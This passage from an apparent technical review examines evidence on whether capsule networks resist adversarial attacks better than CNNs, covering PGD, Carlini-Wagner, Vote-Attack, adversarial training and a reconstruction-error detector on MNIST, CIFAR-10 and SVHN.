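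They concluded that the capsule network was more robust than the 5-layer CNN and slightly less robust than the 9-layer one, and that DeepCaps was more robust than ResNet20. The attack results come from only four images, two from each dataset, though the pattern is plausible. The 5-layer CNN had misclassified one of the two road signs before any attack, and its clean accuracy was 91.3%, compared with 97.6% for the capsule network and 97.7% for the 9-layer CNN.

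The task also differed between networks, because the target was usually the class that each network ranked second. For a 120 km/h sign, the target was "double curve" for the capsule network and a 100 km/h speed limit for the 9-layer CNN. The attack changed the capsule network's answer after 13 rounds, within the allowed limit, but fooled the 9-layer CNN only well past that limit.

Marchisio and colleagues consider it a serious weakness that the capsule network's output probabilities are so close together. It gave the correct sign 3.7% and the runner-up 3.0%, whereas the 9-layer CNN gave 97.6% and 2.1%. The small gap may only reflect how the probabilities are calculated. If they come from a softmax over capsule lengths, which lie between 0 and 1, then with 43 classes the highest possible value is $e/(e+42)$, or about 6.1%. The highest confidence reported for the capsule network on any sign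 is 5.7%. If so, that confidence is close to the maximum, and the gap between two such percentages is a poor measure of how hard the network is to fool.

Marchisio, De Marco and colleagues (2023), in *RobCaps*, ran a larger comparison on MNIST, GTSRB and CIFAR-10. They tested the original capsule network of 2017, DeepCaps, ResNet20, and a plain CNN with the same depth as DeepCaps. These are the accuracies they highlight under PGD:

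| Dataset | Budget (share of pixel range) | DeepCaps | ResNet20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.05 | 1.2% | 86.8% |
| GTSRB | 0.02 | 50.4% | 19.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.005 | 37.5% | 1.4% |

DeepCaps collapsed on the easiest dataset but comfortably beat ResNet20 on the other two. Marchisio and colleagues attribute the reversal to image complexity, arguing that a deep CNN generalises very well on simple data and that capsules help when the features are more complex. Michels and colleagues had found nearly the opposite, with the capsule network stronger on MNIST and weaker on CIFAR-10, so complexity alone cannot explain both results.

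The plain CNN did worse than DeepCaps at every budget on GTSRB and CIFAR-10. Using only that CNN for comparison would have shown a clear win for capsules on both datasets, and using only ResNet20 on MNIST would have shown a lopsided result. The budget can also change which network is more accurate. On MNIST, the original capsule network was less accurate than ResNet20 under small perturbations but overtook it at a budget of about 0.065.

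The budgets in the table are also small. On CIFAR-10, a budget of 0.005 is about 1.3 brightness levels out of 255, roughly a sixth of the 8/255 used in many other tests. At that budget, DeepCaps's accuracy had already dropped from 91.5% to 37.5%. DeepCaps was more robust than ResNet20, but neither network was robust enough to rely on in deployment.

*RobCaps* also reports a Carlini-Wagner attack on 500 images from each dataset. On MNIST, DeepCaps resisted this attack better than ResNet20, the reverse of the PGD result. The attack fooled ResNet20 every time with an average change of 0.94, but fooled DeepCaps only 86.8% of the time with an average change of 1.24. The results may differ partly because PGD limits the change to each pixel, while Carlini-Wagner minimises Euclidean distance.

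A more worrying explanation is that Marchisio and colleagues stopped the Carlini-Wagner attack after at most 10 iterations on MNIST and 5 on CIFAR-10. They treat a need for more iterations as a sign of robustness, but an attacker can run more. Because the attack has no limit on perturbation size, a success rate below 100% usually means that it was stopped too early. The cut-off also affects the distances. On CIFAR-10 the attack fooled every network on every image, with average changes of 0.34 for DeepCaps, 0.23 for the plain CNN and 0.12 for ResNet20. Five iterations may be enough to find some misclassification, but they leave few steps for shrinking the perturbation afterwards, so these averages may not be close to the smallest changes that would have worked.

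Adversarial training made DeepCaps even more robust. After training on PGD images with a budget of 0.03, the average Carlini-Wagner perturbation on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.34 to 0.84, and the attack's success rate fell to 96.6%. The experiment didn't include a CNN trained in the same way, so it can't show whether capsules still help once a network is adversarially trained.

### The claim in recent work

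Reviews have mostly repeated the favourable results. *Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* (2022) takes a middle position, stating that sophisticated attacks can fool capsule networks but that the networks are robust to simpler attacks that defeat CNNs. This is a fair description of the evidence but a weak recommendation for capsule networks, since attackers can use the sophisticated attacks.

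Papers on new architectures still report robustness on the same kind of evidence. *MSPCaps*, the 2025 design that selects the most coherent capsules for voting, claims "superior robustness" from FGSM and ten-step BIM attacks on CIFAR-10. Under attack, it is compared only with the original capsule network of 2017. The large version of MSPCaps has 92.9% clean accuracy and the original 74.9%, so it starts 18 points ahead. The lack of a CNN in the test is odd, because MSPCaps extracts its features with a ResNet-style backbone, and attacking that backbone with an ordinary classifier on top would have shown how much the capsules contributed.

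The small version of MSPCaps uses the same type of routing and has 88.7% clean accuracy. Under attack, its accuracy fell below that of the original capsule network once the budget exceeded 0.01. Its developers attribute this to its small number of parameters. They may be right, but selecting coherent votes was still not enough to make the network robust.

The large version of MSPCaps reportedly stayed highly accurate even as the attacks grew stronger. The network had no adversarial training, so the attacks need checking before anyone credits the architecture. MSPCaps is trained with the margin loss, whose gradient is zero on images that the network classifies confidently. If the attacks also used that loss, they would have left many of the easiest images unchanged. Testing with a different loss, or with adversarial images made against another network, would help to rule this out.

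A network that generalises to new viewpoints is not necessarily robust to adversarial attack. In her doctoral thesis, *Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, Sabour (2025) argues that networks built on part-whole hierarchies have an inherent ability to generalise to new viewpoints, because when an object turns, the poses of its parts change but their relationships to the whole do not. An adversarial perturbation does not have to respect those relationships. It can alter the features from which the network infers the parts, so a network may recognise a toy from an unfamiliar angle and still misclassify it after an invisible change to the image.

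### Why the comparisons disagree

Differences in attack strength explain much of the disagreement. One-step attacks tend to make capsule networks look more robust than they are, and attacks that search for longer tend to reduce or remove their advantage over convolutional networks. In tests by Michels and colleagues, the capsule network did better on every dataset against perturbations built from FGSM steps, but only on MNIST against the Carlini-Wagner attack.

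Unequal clean accuracy also makes comparisons harder to interpret, because robust accuracy counts an image as wrong whether the attack changed the answer or the network had already misclassified it. If one network classifies 95% of clean images correctly and another 75%, and an attack flips a third of each network's correct answers, their robust accuracies are about 63% and 50%. The first looks 13 points more robust, although the attack was equally effective on both. Hinton and colleagues matched their networks' clean accuracy when they tested new viewpoints, but not when they tested attacks, for which they used fully trained models. Those models differed in clean error by 3.4 points, which is too little to explain the gap in robust accuracy. In the MSPCaps comparison, the difference in clean accuracy could explain a good part of the gap.

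The larger network was not always more robust. The CNN that Hinton and colleagues attacked had over 13 times as many parameters as their capsule network and was easier to fool. ResNet20, which has fewer parameters than DeepCaps, was more robust than DeepCaps on MNIST but less robust on CIFAR-10. Depth, training and layer type change along with size in these experiments, so none of them isolates the effect of capsules. The closest to a controlled comparison uses the plain CNN in *RobCaps*, which has the same depth as DeepCaps. However, that CNN uses batch normalisation and a cross-entropy loss where DeepCaps uses squashing and the margin loss, and the choice of loss affects any attack that follows its gradient.

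The Carlini-Wagner attacks in both Michels and colleagues and *RobCaps* are targeted, so a capsule network could do well against them even if an untargeted attack could find a nearer error in another class. DeepFool, which is untargeted, should have found such errors, but on three of the four datasets it did worse against capsule networks than the targeted attack did. An untargeted attack with the Carlini-Wagner objective, run to convergence on networks of equal clean accuracy, would have been a much better test, but neither paper includes one.

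## Attacking the votes before routing

The white-box attacks in the earlier comparisons all followed gradients from the network's final output back through routing to the pixels. Gu and colleagues suspected that routing makes those gradients misleading. At the 2021 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), they presented an attack on the votes, which the network computes before routing. They knew of no earlier attack designed for capsule networks.

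### How PGD changes the votes

The capsule network used to analyse the votes classified 92.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, but only 17.3% under a PGD attack. The attack left most votes for the correct class nearly at right angles to that class's output capsule.

The output capsule points in the same direction as the weighted sum $s_j$, so the length of that sum is

$$\lVert s_j\rVert = \sum_i c_{ij}\,\lVert \hat{u}_{j|i}\rVert \cos\theta_{ij}$$

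where $\theta_{ij}$ is the angle between a vote and the output capsule. A vote at right angles has a cosine of zero and adds nothing, however long it is. If every cosine fell to a tenth of its former value and nothing else changed, a sum of length 3 would shrink to 0.3, and the capsule's output length would drop from 0.9 to about 0.08.

This also explains why the cosines gather near zero instead of turning negative. A length can't be negative, so the positive terms must at least balance the negative ones. Because the capsule is computed from the sum of the votes, the attacker can't make the votes as a group oppose it, but can scatter them until they nearly cancel.

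For the leading wrong class, the attack increased both the length of the positive votes and their coupling coefficients, so the sum grew longer.

### Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack

Gu and colleagues call the ordinary approach Caps-Attack because it works on the output capsules. They take the logarithm of each capsule's length as its score and maximise the cross-entropy loss, which is the usual training loss for CNNs. The softmax in that loss cancels the logarithm, so the attacker maximises

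$$-\log \frac{\lVert v_y\rVert}{\sum_k \lVert v_k\rVert}$$

where $y$ is the correct class. In other words, the attacker tries to reduce the correct capsule's share of the total length.

Caps-Attack is a fairer test than an attack on the margin loss. Suppose the correct capsule has a length of 0.95 and the other nine each have a length of 0.05. The margin loss is zero, but under Caps-Attack the correct capsule's share of the total length is 0.68 and the loss is 0.39, so the attack has a gradient to follow. A flat margin loss therefore can't explain why the capsule network withstood Caps-Attack better than a CNN.

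Vote-Attack uses the same loss but replaces each output capsule with the squashed average of all $N$ votes for that class:

$$\bar{v}_j = g\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\hat{u}_{j|i}\Big)$$

where $g$ is the squashing function. The attacker computes no coupling coefficients and passes no gradients through routing. The finished image then goes through the complete network, including routing, and the attack succeeds only if that network misclassifies it.

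An attack on the average vote can fool the full network because routing begins with equal weights. In the first pass, each class's weighted sum points in the same direction as its average vote, and the class with the longest average vote leads. If the attacker has given a wrong class the longest average vote, later passes will often widen its lead.

Gu and colleagues also tried two variants on CIFAR-10 with PGD. Squashing each vote before averaging reduced the network's accuracy to 4.06%, compared with 4.83% under the main version. Computing a separate loss for each vote and averaging the losses left accuracy at 43.31%, so this variant was much weaker than even Caps-Attack. They explain that a few strong votes can dominate the gradient when each vote has its own loss. The strength of the attack therefore depends at least as much on the choice of objective as on leaving out routing.

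### Results with matched networks

The main comparison was between a standard ResNet-18, an 18-layer CNN, and a capsule network that used the same ResNet-18 layers to extract its features. The capsule network grouped those features into 1,024 primary capsules of 8 values, and each capsule cast a vote for each of the ten classes. Both networks had the same training schedule. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.18% for the ResNet and 92.80% for the capsule network, and on SVHN it was 94.46% and 94.16%. The two networks were much better matched than those in most of the earlier comparisons.

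The budget was 0.031 of the pixel range on CIFAR-10 (about 8/255) and 0.047 on SVHN (about 12/255). DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner had a budget of 1.0 in Euclidean distance. The momentum iterative method (MIM) is a version of BIM that carries over part of the direction of its earlier steps. The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five runs.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: ResNet | Capsules, Caps-Attack | Capsules, Vote-Attack | SVHN: ResNet | Capsules, Caps-Attack | Capsules, Vote-Attack |
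|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 16.60 | 44.55 | 26.21 | 14.57 | 58.32 | 49.16 |
| BIM | 0.15 | 24.43 | 8.12 | 2.90 | 50.25 | 31.46 |
| MIM | 0 | 21.69 | 9.20 | 0.06 | 40.09 | 14.22 |
| PGD | 0 | 17.30 | 4.83 | 0.06 | 34.82 | 8.11 |
| DeepFool | 0.08 | 26.55 | 20.83 | 3.05 | 45.76 | 39.31 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 0.24 | 18.91 | 6.66 | 2.16 | 44.29 | 27.94 |

Vote-Attack did better than Caps-Attack in every comparison. Under PGD, it removed about 72% of the capsule network's lead over the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 77% on SVHN. It improved DeepFool the least, which fits Michels and colleagues' results suggesting that DeepFool is a poor attack on capsule networks.

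Vote-Attack was also faster than Caps-Attack, though Gu and colleagues overstate the gain. On one V100 GPU, a PGD attack on a CIFAR-10 image took the capsule network 472 milliseconds with Caps-Attack and 415 with Vote-Attack, which is 12% less. The same attack on the ResNet took 325 milliseconds. DeepFool's time fell by about half, from 608 to 295 milliseconds.

### Evidence that routing misleads the gradient

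Routing is the main difference between the two networks, and Gu and colleagues base their conjecture about obfuscated gradients on this. They could have tested the conjecture more directly with backward pass differentiable approximation, which would keep routing when computing the output but replace it with a simpler function when computing the gradient. They considered this but judged it hard to do for several routing iterations.

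Small gradients alone can't weaken FGSM or PGD, because these attacks use only the gradients' signs. *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale* (Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues, 2023) reports that gradients vanish in capsule networks during training and leave many capsules unused, but this finding has limited relevance here for the same reason. Routing or some other part of the capsule layers would have to change the signs or make gradients exactly zero to weaken a sign-based attack.

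The FGSM results suggest that something like this happens. FGSM takes a single step of fixed size from the original image, so its Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack versions can differ only in which pixel values they raise, lower or leave unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the capsule network's accuracy was 44.55% under Caps-Attack and 26.21% under Vote-Attack.

Zero gradients seem the less likely explanation. Among images on which the attacks succeeded, FGSM changed about 3,055 of the 3,072 pixel values on average, whichever network or objective it used. If routing had set many gradient entries to zero, FGSM would have changed fewer values on the capsule network. However, this average excludes any image whose gradient was zero everywhere, because the attack would have failed on it, so such images could still explain part of the difference.

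The coupling coefficients could plausibly give the gradient the wrong signs. Suppose a primary capsule gives 0.9 of its weight to the correct class. The other nine classes then receive about 0.011 each, so changes in its votes for them have little effect on the gradient. If enough votes changed, routing would give those votes much more weight, but the gradient can miss this because it describes only the effect of a tiny change. Vote-Attack gives every vote the same weight throughout.

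Gu and colleagues also report that after ten BIM steps on CIFAR-10, the total change across all pixel values (scaled from 0 to 1) was 43.7 with Vote-Attack and 28.8 with Caps-Attack. They attribute the larger change to more consistent gradients, since steps in the same direction add up and steps in opposite directions cancel. But the measurement is weak support for this explanation at best, because on SVHN the totals were almost equal, at 35.1 and 33.0, even though Vote-Attack had a larger advantage in accuracy there.

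Squashing could also be responsible, because Vote-Attack changes more than routing. It replaces the network's weighted sum of votes with an average. A small percentage change in the length of $s$ changes the squashed length by $2/(1+\lVert s\rVert^2)$ times that percentage. This factor is 0.2 for a correct capsule of length 0.9 and 1.8 for a wrong capsule of length 0.1. Under Caps-Attack, the correct class therefore has much less influence on the gradient than its greater length would suggest. The average of 1,024 votes is so short that the factor is close to 2 for every class. Vote-Attack thus removes this imbalance along with routing, and the published experiments don't separate the two effects.

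Some later evidence suggests that routing itself makes errors harder for PGD to find. When Marchisio and colleagues trained DeepCaps with only one routing pass, it was less robust to PGD than the normal version on both CIFAR-10 and MNIST, though only slightly on MNIST. The Carlini-Wagner attack gave the opposite ranking, but they ran it for at most ten iterations.

Targeted attacks provide stronger evidence that Caps-Attack missed errors, whatever the cause. On SVHN, a PGD version of Caps-Attack with random target classes made the capsule network output the target on 68.94% of images, so at most 31.06% could have remained correctly classified. The untargeted version left 34.82% correct, although its task was easier. Gu and colleagues used the same networks in both tests, and there is no indication that they changed the budget. The untargeted attack had therefore missed errors it could have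 found, as DeepFool did in Michels and colleagues' tests.

Transferred images support the same conclusion. PGD images made on a ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time on CIFAR-10. The network misclassified 82.7% of images under white-box Caps-Attack and 95.17% under white-box Vote-Attack. An attacker without access to the capsule network did better than one with full access, which is the usual sign of gradient masking. Images made on VGG19, a CNN with different feature layers, still fooled the capsule network 80.38% of the time.

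Gu and colleagues attribute the high rate for ResNet-18 to the feature layers that the two networks share. This is a good explanation of why the images transfer, but not of why the white-box attacks did worse, since a white-box attacker has access to the same layers. Transfer was much weaker in the other direction. Images made on a capsule network fooled ResNet-18 37.59% of the time with Caps-Attack and 43.45% with Vote-Attack.

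*Effectiveness of the Recent Advances in Capsule Networks* likewise says the 2018 black-box results for EM routing probably indicate that the white-box methods were ineffective against capsules.

### Adversarial training

Gu and colleagues also trained both networks on adversarial examples, using PGD with 8 steps for training and 40 for testing. The capsule network's training images came from either Caps-Attack alone or a loss combining Caps-Attack and Vote-Attack. All figures in the table are percentages.

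| Dataset | Network and training attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under Caps-Attack | Accuracy under Vote-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, Caps-Attack | 75.00 | 45.49 | 43.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | Capsules, both attacks | 76.42 | 49.62 | 44.12 |
| SVHN | Capsules, Caps-Attack | 86.00 | 33.40 | 30.44 |
| SVHN | Capsules, both attacks | 83.89 | 39.13 | 34.92 |

The adversarially trained ResNet had 79.45% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 43.91% under attack. On SVHN it had 87.90% and 36.05%. With ordinary adversarial training, the capsule network therefore had no advantage in robust accuracy on either dataset and was less accurate on clean images.

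Part of the difference in robust accuracy comes from differences in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the attack left the capsule network with 58% of its clean accuracy and the ResNet with 55%. On SVHN, the figures were 35% and 41%, so neither network is consistently better by this measure.

With training on both attacks, the capsule network was 5.7 percentage points ahead of the ResNet on CIFAR-10 and 3.1 ahead on SVHN under Caps-Attack, the ordinary attack. Under Vote-Attack, it was 0.2 points ahead on CIFAR-10, well within the variation between runs, and 1.1 points behind on SVHN. Testing with Caps-Attack alone would have misleadingly shown a clear advantage for capsules on both datasets.

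Gu and colleagues found that training on Vote-Attack alone was ineffective. Vote-Attack covers only part of the network, so the network can learn to adjust its routing to compensate without making its votes more robust. This could also explain why training on both attacks improved CIFAR-10 accuracy by 4.1 points under Caps-Attack but only 0.5 under Vote-Attack.

### The advantage that remains

Without adversarial training, the capsule network still had a small lead under Vote-Attack. With PGD, the lead was 4.8 points on CIFAR-10 and 8.1 on SVHN. Gu and colleagues do not conclude that capsule networks are more robust, noting that the capsule network had more parameters and that a stronger attack might reduce its accuracy further.

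The extra parameters are the weaker reason. The vote matrices contain 1,024 × 8 × 160 values, about 1.3 million, which increases a ResNet-18's parameter count by roughly 11%. Earlier comparisons found little evidence that larger networks are reliably harder to fool.

The Vote-Attack paper's own experiments give good reason to expect stronger attacks to succeed. If the images transferred from ResNet-18 fooled the capsule network 97.53% of the time, at most about 2.5% remained correctly classified, roughly half as many as Vote-Attack left. On SVHN, Vote-Attack with one random target per image succeeded 91.68% of the time, which leaves at most 8.32% correct, almost the same as the 8.11% left by the untargeted version. An attacker who tried all nine wrong classes in turn would probably do better than either.

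The capsule network's advantage also shrank when Gu and colleagues shifted CIFAR-10 test images by up to 2 pixels and rotated them by up to 15 degrees. Accuracy fell from 17.30% to 5.82% under Caps-Attack and from 4.83% to 1.15% under Vote-Attack. Clean accuracy also fell, from 92.80% to 86.09%, but that loss is much too small to account for the drops under attack.

Later writers have not always described these results correctly. Mitterreiter and colleagues cite them as showing that capsule networks can be fooled as easily as CNNs, which is a stronger conclusion than Gu and colleagues drew. In a test of the reconstruction detector on Fashion-MNIST, Vote-Attack had a success rate of 94.7% and an undetected rate of 55.3%. The survey *Learning with Capsules* misreports these figures as showing that an adversarially trained capsule network kept 55.3% accuracy out of 94.7%. In his 2022 thesis,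 Gu went further than the 2021 paper, writing that capsule networks do not perform better than CNNs and that routing can even harm robustness, but that summary covers shifted and rotated images as well as adversarial attacks.

### Tests that are still missing

AutoAttack would answer several of the remaining questions. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) describes it as a combination of untargeted and targeted versions of PGD with automatic step sizes, a targeted attack that searches for the nearest class boundary, and Square Attack. Square Attack needs no gradients, so *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) considers results under AutoAttack unlikely to be inflated by obfuscated gradients. The targeted attacks would also address the weakness of the untargeted attacks on SVHN.

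As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an AutoAttack or certified evaluation of a capsule network, or tried a gradient-free attack on Gu and colleagues' networks. Researchers have rarely used Vote-Attack. Marchisio and colleagues didn't include it in their 2023 comparison, and *MSPCaps* relied on FGSM and BIM in 2025.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2024) also used only an ordinary attack in *OrthCaps*, which replaces iterative routing with a form of attention. They ran 40-step PGD on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.1, about three times the usual size. Their network kept 23.52% accuracy, compared with 14.62% for the original capsule network and 0.35% for a 7-layer CNN.

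These figures need an adaptive test before they count as evidence of robustness. The attention function in OrthCaps sets small coupling coefficients to exactly zero, and an earlier pruning step discards some capsules entirely, so no gradient passes along those paths. An attacker could instead attack the votes before attention is applied, as Vote-Attack does. Geng and colleagues also treat attack time as a measure of robustness, but an attack may be slow only because the network is slow to run.

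The 2018 robustness claim for EM routing has not been tested against Vote-Attack either. EM-routing capsules represent the presence of an entity with a separate activation rather than the length of a vector, so Vote-Attack would need changes. Gu and colleagues suggest attacking those activations but leave this to future work.

They also propose certification, which would remove the dependence on finding a good enough attack. A certified classifier guarantees for each image that no perturbation within a given radius can change the answer. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) describes one way to obtain this guarantee, by bounding how much the output can change for a given change in the input. If no capsule's length can change by more than $L$ times the size of the perturbation, then a capsule of length 0.9 will stay longer than one of length 0.1 until the perturbation reaches $0.4/L$. Finding a useful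 value of $L$ would be difficult with iterative routing, because the coupling coefficients depend on the votes they multiply. A bound that allows for the worst case in every pass could be so large that the guaranteed radius is close to zero.

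## Detecting adversarial images by their reconstruction error

Vote-Attack removed most of the capsule network's advantage over a comparable CNN. In 2018, Frosst and colleagues had instead assumed that an attacker would sometimes fool the classifier, and tried to detect when that happened. Their detector, DARCCC, needs a network that can reconstruct an image from the winning capsule. The 2017 capsule network already included one, so they only had to add a threshold on the reconstruction error.

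### The reconstruction network

Sabour and colleagues included the reconstruction network, or decoder, to improve classification. The decoder takes the 160 output values of the ten digit capsules and sets all of them to zero except the 16 that belong to one digit. The resulting values pass through two fully connected layers of 512 and 1,024 units, and an output layer then produces a grey level for each of the 784 pixels. The decoder accounts for about 1.4 million of the network's 8.2 million parameters.

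During training, the decoder receives the capsule for the correct digit, even when the network has predicted another one. The training loss includes the sum of squared differences between the original and rebuilt pixels, multiplied by 0.0005 so that it does not dominate the margin loss. The gradient of this error passes back into the capsules, which requires the correct capsule's 16 values to record how the digit was drawn. The margin loss alone would only require that capsule to be long.

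After training, nobody tells the network which digit is correct, so the detector uses the capsule that won. It classifies the image $x$, zeroes all the other class capsules, decodes the remaining pose parameters $v_{f(x)}$ into an image $r(v_{f(x)})$, and measures the Euclidean distance to the input:

$$d(x) = \lVert r(v_{f(x)}) - x \rVert_2$$

If the distance exceeds a threshold $\theta$, the detector flags the input as adversarial.

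### Setting the threshold

Frosst et al. and Qin et al. set $\theta$ at the 95th percentile of reconstruction distances for clean validation images. This requires no adversarial examples, so the detector is not tuned to any particular attack. They did not try to find the best threshold, which would depend on how often the system is attacked.

In an example with invented numbers, 950 of a developer's 1,000 clean validation digits have a reconstruction error of 4.0 or less, so the developer sets $\theta = 4.0$. The detector then receives a clean image of a 4, and the reconstruction is off by 0.1 of the pixel range at each of the 784 pixels. The distance is $0.1 \times \sqrt{784} = 2.8$, which is below $\theta$, so the detector accepts the image.

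An attacker now alters the 4 so that the network classifies it as a 3. The decoder draws something like a 3, which differs from the input by 0.7 at 50 pixels where the strokes don't match and by 0.1 at the other 734. The distance is $\sqrt{50 \times 0.49 + 734 \times 0.01} \approx 5.6$, so the detector flags the image. It would also flag a clean but oddly written 4 with a distance of 4.3, which would be among the 5% of clean images flagged by mistake.

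The same threshold applies to every class. If clean 8s are harder to reconstruct than clean 1s, more than 5% of the 8s may trigger false alarms, while an attacker who aims for a 1 can cause more reconstruction error without being detected. *Unsupervised Detection of Adversarial Examples with Model Explanations* (2021) describes a related detector that avoids this with a separate reconstruction network and threshold for each class. The networks reconstruct an explanation of the classifier's decision, such as a gradient map, instead of the image.

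### Why a 4 misread as a 3 should reconstruct badly

The position of the 16 non-zero values determines which digit the decoder draws. In training, whenever those values came from the capsule for 3, the image to be rebuilt was a 3. The decoder therefore learned to turn them into wide, narrow, thick or slanted 3s, and was never trained to turn them into a 4.

As this account predicts, Qin and colleagues found that for clean MNIST images, reconstructions from the correct capsule were much closer to the input than reconstructions from the other nine. Frosst and colleagues give the examples of a 6 and a 9 altered by FGSM so that the network classified them as 1s. Both reconstructions looked more like a 1 than like the input.

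Many earlier detectors tested whether an image resembled the training data. A slightly altered 4 may pass that test because it still looks like an ordinary 4. DARCCC requires an image to resemble its predicted class, so a 4 that is misclassified as a 3 would have to resemble a 3.

Some misclassified images will still reconstruct well. Sabour and colleagues show an ambiguous 5 that their network misclassified as a 3. The decoder could draw a reasonable 5 from one capsule and a reasonable 3 from the other, and both resembled the input, so a detector based on reconstruction error would probably accept the image.

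A mismatch between classes can't be the whole explanation, however, because Frosst and colleagues found that DARCCC flagged altered images even when the network still classified them correctly. They also decoded FGSM images from each capsule, and none of the reconstructions looked sensible, including those from the correct class.

The perturbation itself probably accounts for much of this. The decoder has learned to draw clean digits, so it can't reproduce the attacker's noise, and the missing noise adds to the distance. If an attacker changes every MNIST pixel by the full budget of 0.3, the noise alone has a length of $0.3 \times 28 = 8.4$. If only half the pixels change, the length is 5.9. Both exceed the 2.8 assumed above for a clean digit, so a detector could catch such an attack without distinguishing 3s from 4s.

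In their 2020 paper on deflected attacks, Qin and colleagues used PGD to make a capsule network classify a 4 as a 3. When they fed the reconstruction from the capsule for 3 back into the network, it classified that image as a 4. The network's decoder also receives information from capsules reserved for the background, which may have carried part of the 4. One of two further detectors in the paper is based on this mismatch between how the network classifies an input and how it classifies the reconstruction.

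### Convolutional networks with the same detector

A CNN has no class capsules, so Frosst and colleagues divided its last hidden layer into one group of units per class and used each group's sum as the score for its class. The decoder receives only the predicted class's group, with the others set to zero. They called this network "Masked CNN+R", and Qin and colleagues renamed it CNN+CR, for conditional reconstruction.

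Both papers also tested CNN+R, which passes the entire last hidden layer to the decoder unmasked. The decoder can then use information about every class, so a wrong prediction doesn't make it reconstruct the wrong object. Comparing CNN+CR with CNN+R shows how much conditioning on the prediction improves detection.

All three networks had the same number of parameters and trained for the same number of epochs. Their error rates on clean images were also close, at 0.6% to 0.7% on MNIST, 9.3% to 9.6% on Fashion-MNIST and 9.3% to 10.7% on SVHN. The capsule network had the highest error on SVHN. The comparison is well matched, but the SVHN networks were weak, whereas the two SVHN networks that Gu and colleagues later attacked had error rates of about 5.5% to 6%.

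### Results against standard attacks

Qin and colleagues attacked the three networks with FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner, none of which takes the detector into account. PGD had a perturbation budget of 0.3 on MNIST and 0.1 on the other two datasets, and ran for 200 to 1,000 steps. Carlini-Wagner ran for 1,000 iterations. Each table entry gives the success rate and then the undetected rate, in per cent.

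| Dataset | Attack | Capsules | CNN+CR | CNN+R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | PGD, targeted | 86 / 0 | 95 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST | PGD, untargeted | 99 / 0 | 100 / 0 | 100 / 0 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 99 / 2 | 89 / 8 | 100 / 47 |
| MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 19 | 100 / 28 | 100 / 63 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, targeted | 55 / 10 | 89 / 28 | 98 / 19 |
| Fashion-MNIST | PGD, untargeted | 87 / 51 | 100 / 24 | 100 / 34 |
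| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 100 / 26 | 87 / 37 | 99 / 81 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 68 | 100 / 72 | 100 / 87 |
| SVHN | PGD, targeted | 84 / 46 | 99 / 90 | 100 / 86 |
| SVHN | PGD, untargeted | 99 / 68 | 100 / 89 | 100 / 92 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner, targeted | 100 / 90 | 99 / 93 | 100 / 94 |
| SVHN | Carlini-Wagner, untargeted | 100 / 94 | 100 / 90 | 100 / 95 |

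On MNIST, the detector caught every successful PGD attack on all three networks, including CNN+R, even though its decoder isn't restricted to the predicted class. This fits the idea that a perturbation budget of 0.3 adds enough noise to make the attack detectable.

The Carlini-Wagner attack makes smaller changes, so it leaves much less noise to detect. Against this attack, conditioning the reconstruction on the predicted class made a large difference. On MNIST, 47% of targeted attempts fooled CNN+R undetected, compared with 8% for CNN+CR and 2% for the capsule network. The CNN+CR figure may be slightly too low, because the attack's 89% success rate suggests that it was weaker than it could have been, but the gap between CNN+R and CNN+CR is far too large to be explained by this.

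Under targeted PGD, conditioning did not help the CNNs. CNN+CR had a higher undetected rate than CNN+R on both Fashion-MNIST and SVHN.

Qin and colleagues write in their abstract that capsule networks "always perform better" than CNNs, but their results contradict this. Across all four attacks, targeted and untargeted, the capsule network had the lowest undetected rate, or tied for it, in 21 of 24 comparisons. CNN+CR beat it under untargeted Carlini-Wagner on SVHN, and both CNNs beat it under untargeted BIM and PGD on Fashion-MNIST. In that PGD comparison, 51% of attempts fooled the capsule network undetected, compared with 24% for CNN+CR and 34% for CNN+R.

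Fashion-MNIST contains several classes that look alike, including shirts, pullovers and coats. An untargeted attack can use whichever wrong class is easiest to reach. If the capsule network tends to confuse a shirt with a pullover while the CNNs can be pushed towards less similar classes, the capsule network's reconstructions of the wrong class would be closer to the input, making the attacks harder to detect. A randomly chosen target usually prevents the attack from using a similar class, and the capsule network did best against targeted attacks.

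The capsule network's low undetected rates also have different causes on different datasets. On Fashion-MNIST, targeted PGD fooled the capsule network 55% of the time, and the detector missed 18% of those successful attacks. It missed 19% for CNN+R, so the capsule network's undetected rate was lower almost entirely because its classifier was harder to fool. On SVHN, the capsule network's reconstructions were better at exposing attacks. The detector missed 55% of the successful attacks on the capsule network, compared with 86% for CNN+R and 91% for CNN+CR.

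Even so, the method fails on SVHN. Targeted Carlini-Wagner attacks fooled the capsule network on every image, and the detector flagged only 10% of them, with a threshold set to flag 5% of clean images. It flagged 6% of untargeted attacks, which is barely better than flagging images at random. An attacker could therefore evade the detector without knowing it existed, by choosing the right standard attack.

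The survey *Learning with Capsules* describes the reconstruction network as making capsule networks more robust to standard attacks. This is a misleading summary of these results, because the detector never corrects a wrong answer. PGD still changed the capsule network's prediction in most attempts on every dataset, and a system that rejects an image has to decide what to do without a classification.

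Attackers can minimise the reconstruction error along with the classification loss. Qin and colleagues built such an attack themselves, and Gu and colleagues report that a version of Vote-Attack adapted in this way bypasses the detector.

### Transferred and corrupted images

Frosst and colleagues made their black-box images by running FGSM on a plain CNN with no reconstruction network. DARCCC detected these images accurately with all three classifiers. A separate white-box test used BIM with steps of 0.01 and let the maximum perturbation grow with the number of steps. DARCCC detected some of these attacks with all three classifiers on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, but only with the capsule network on SVHN.

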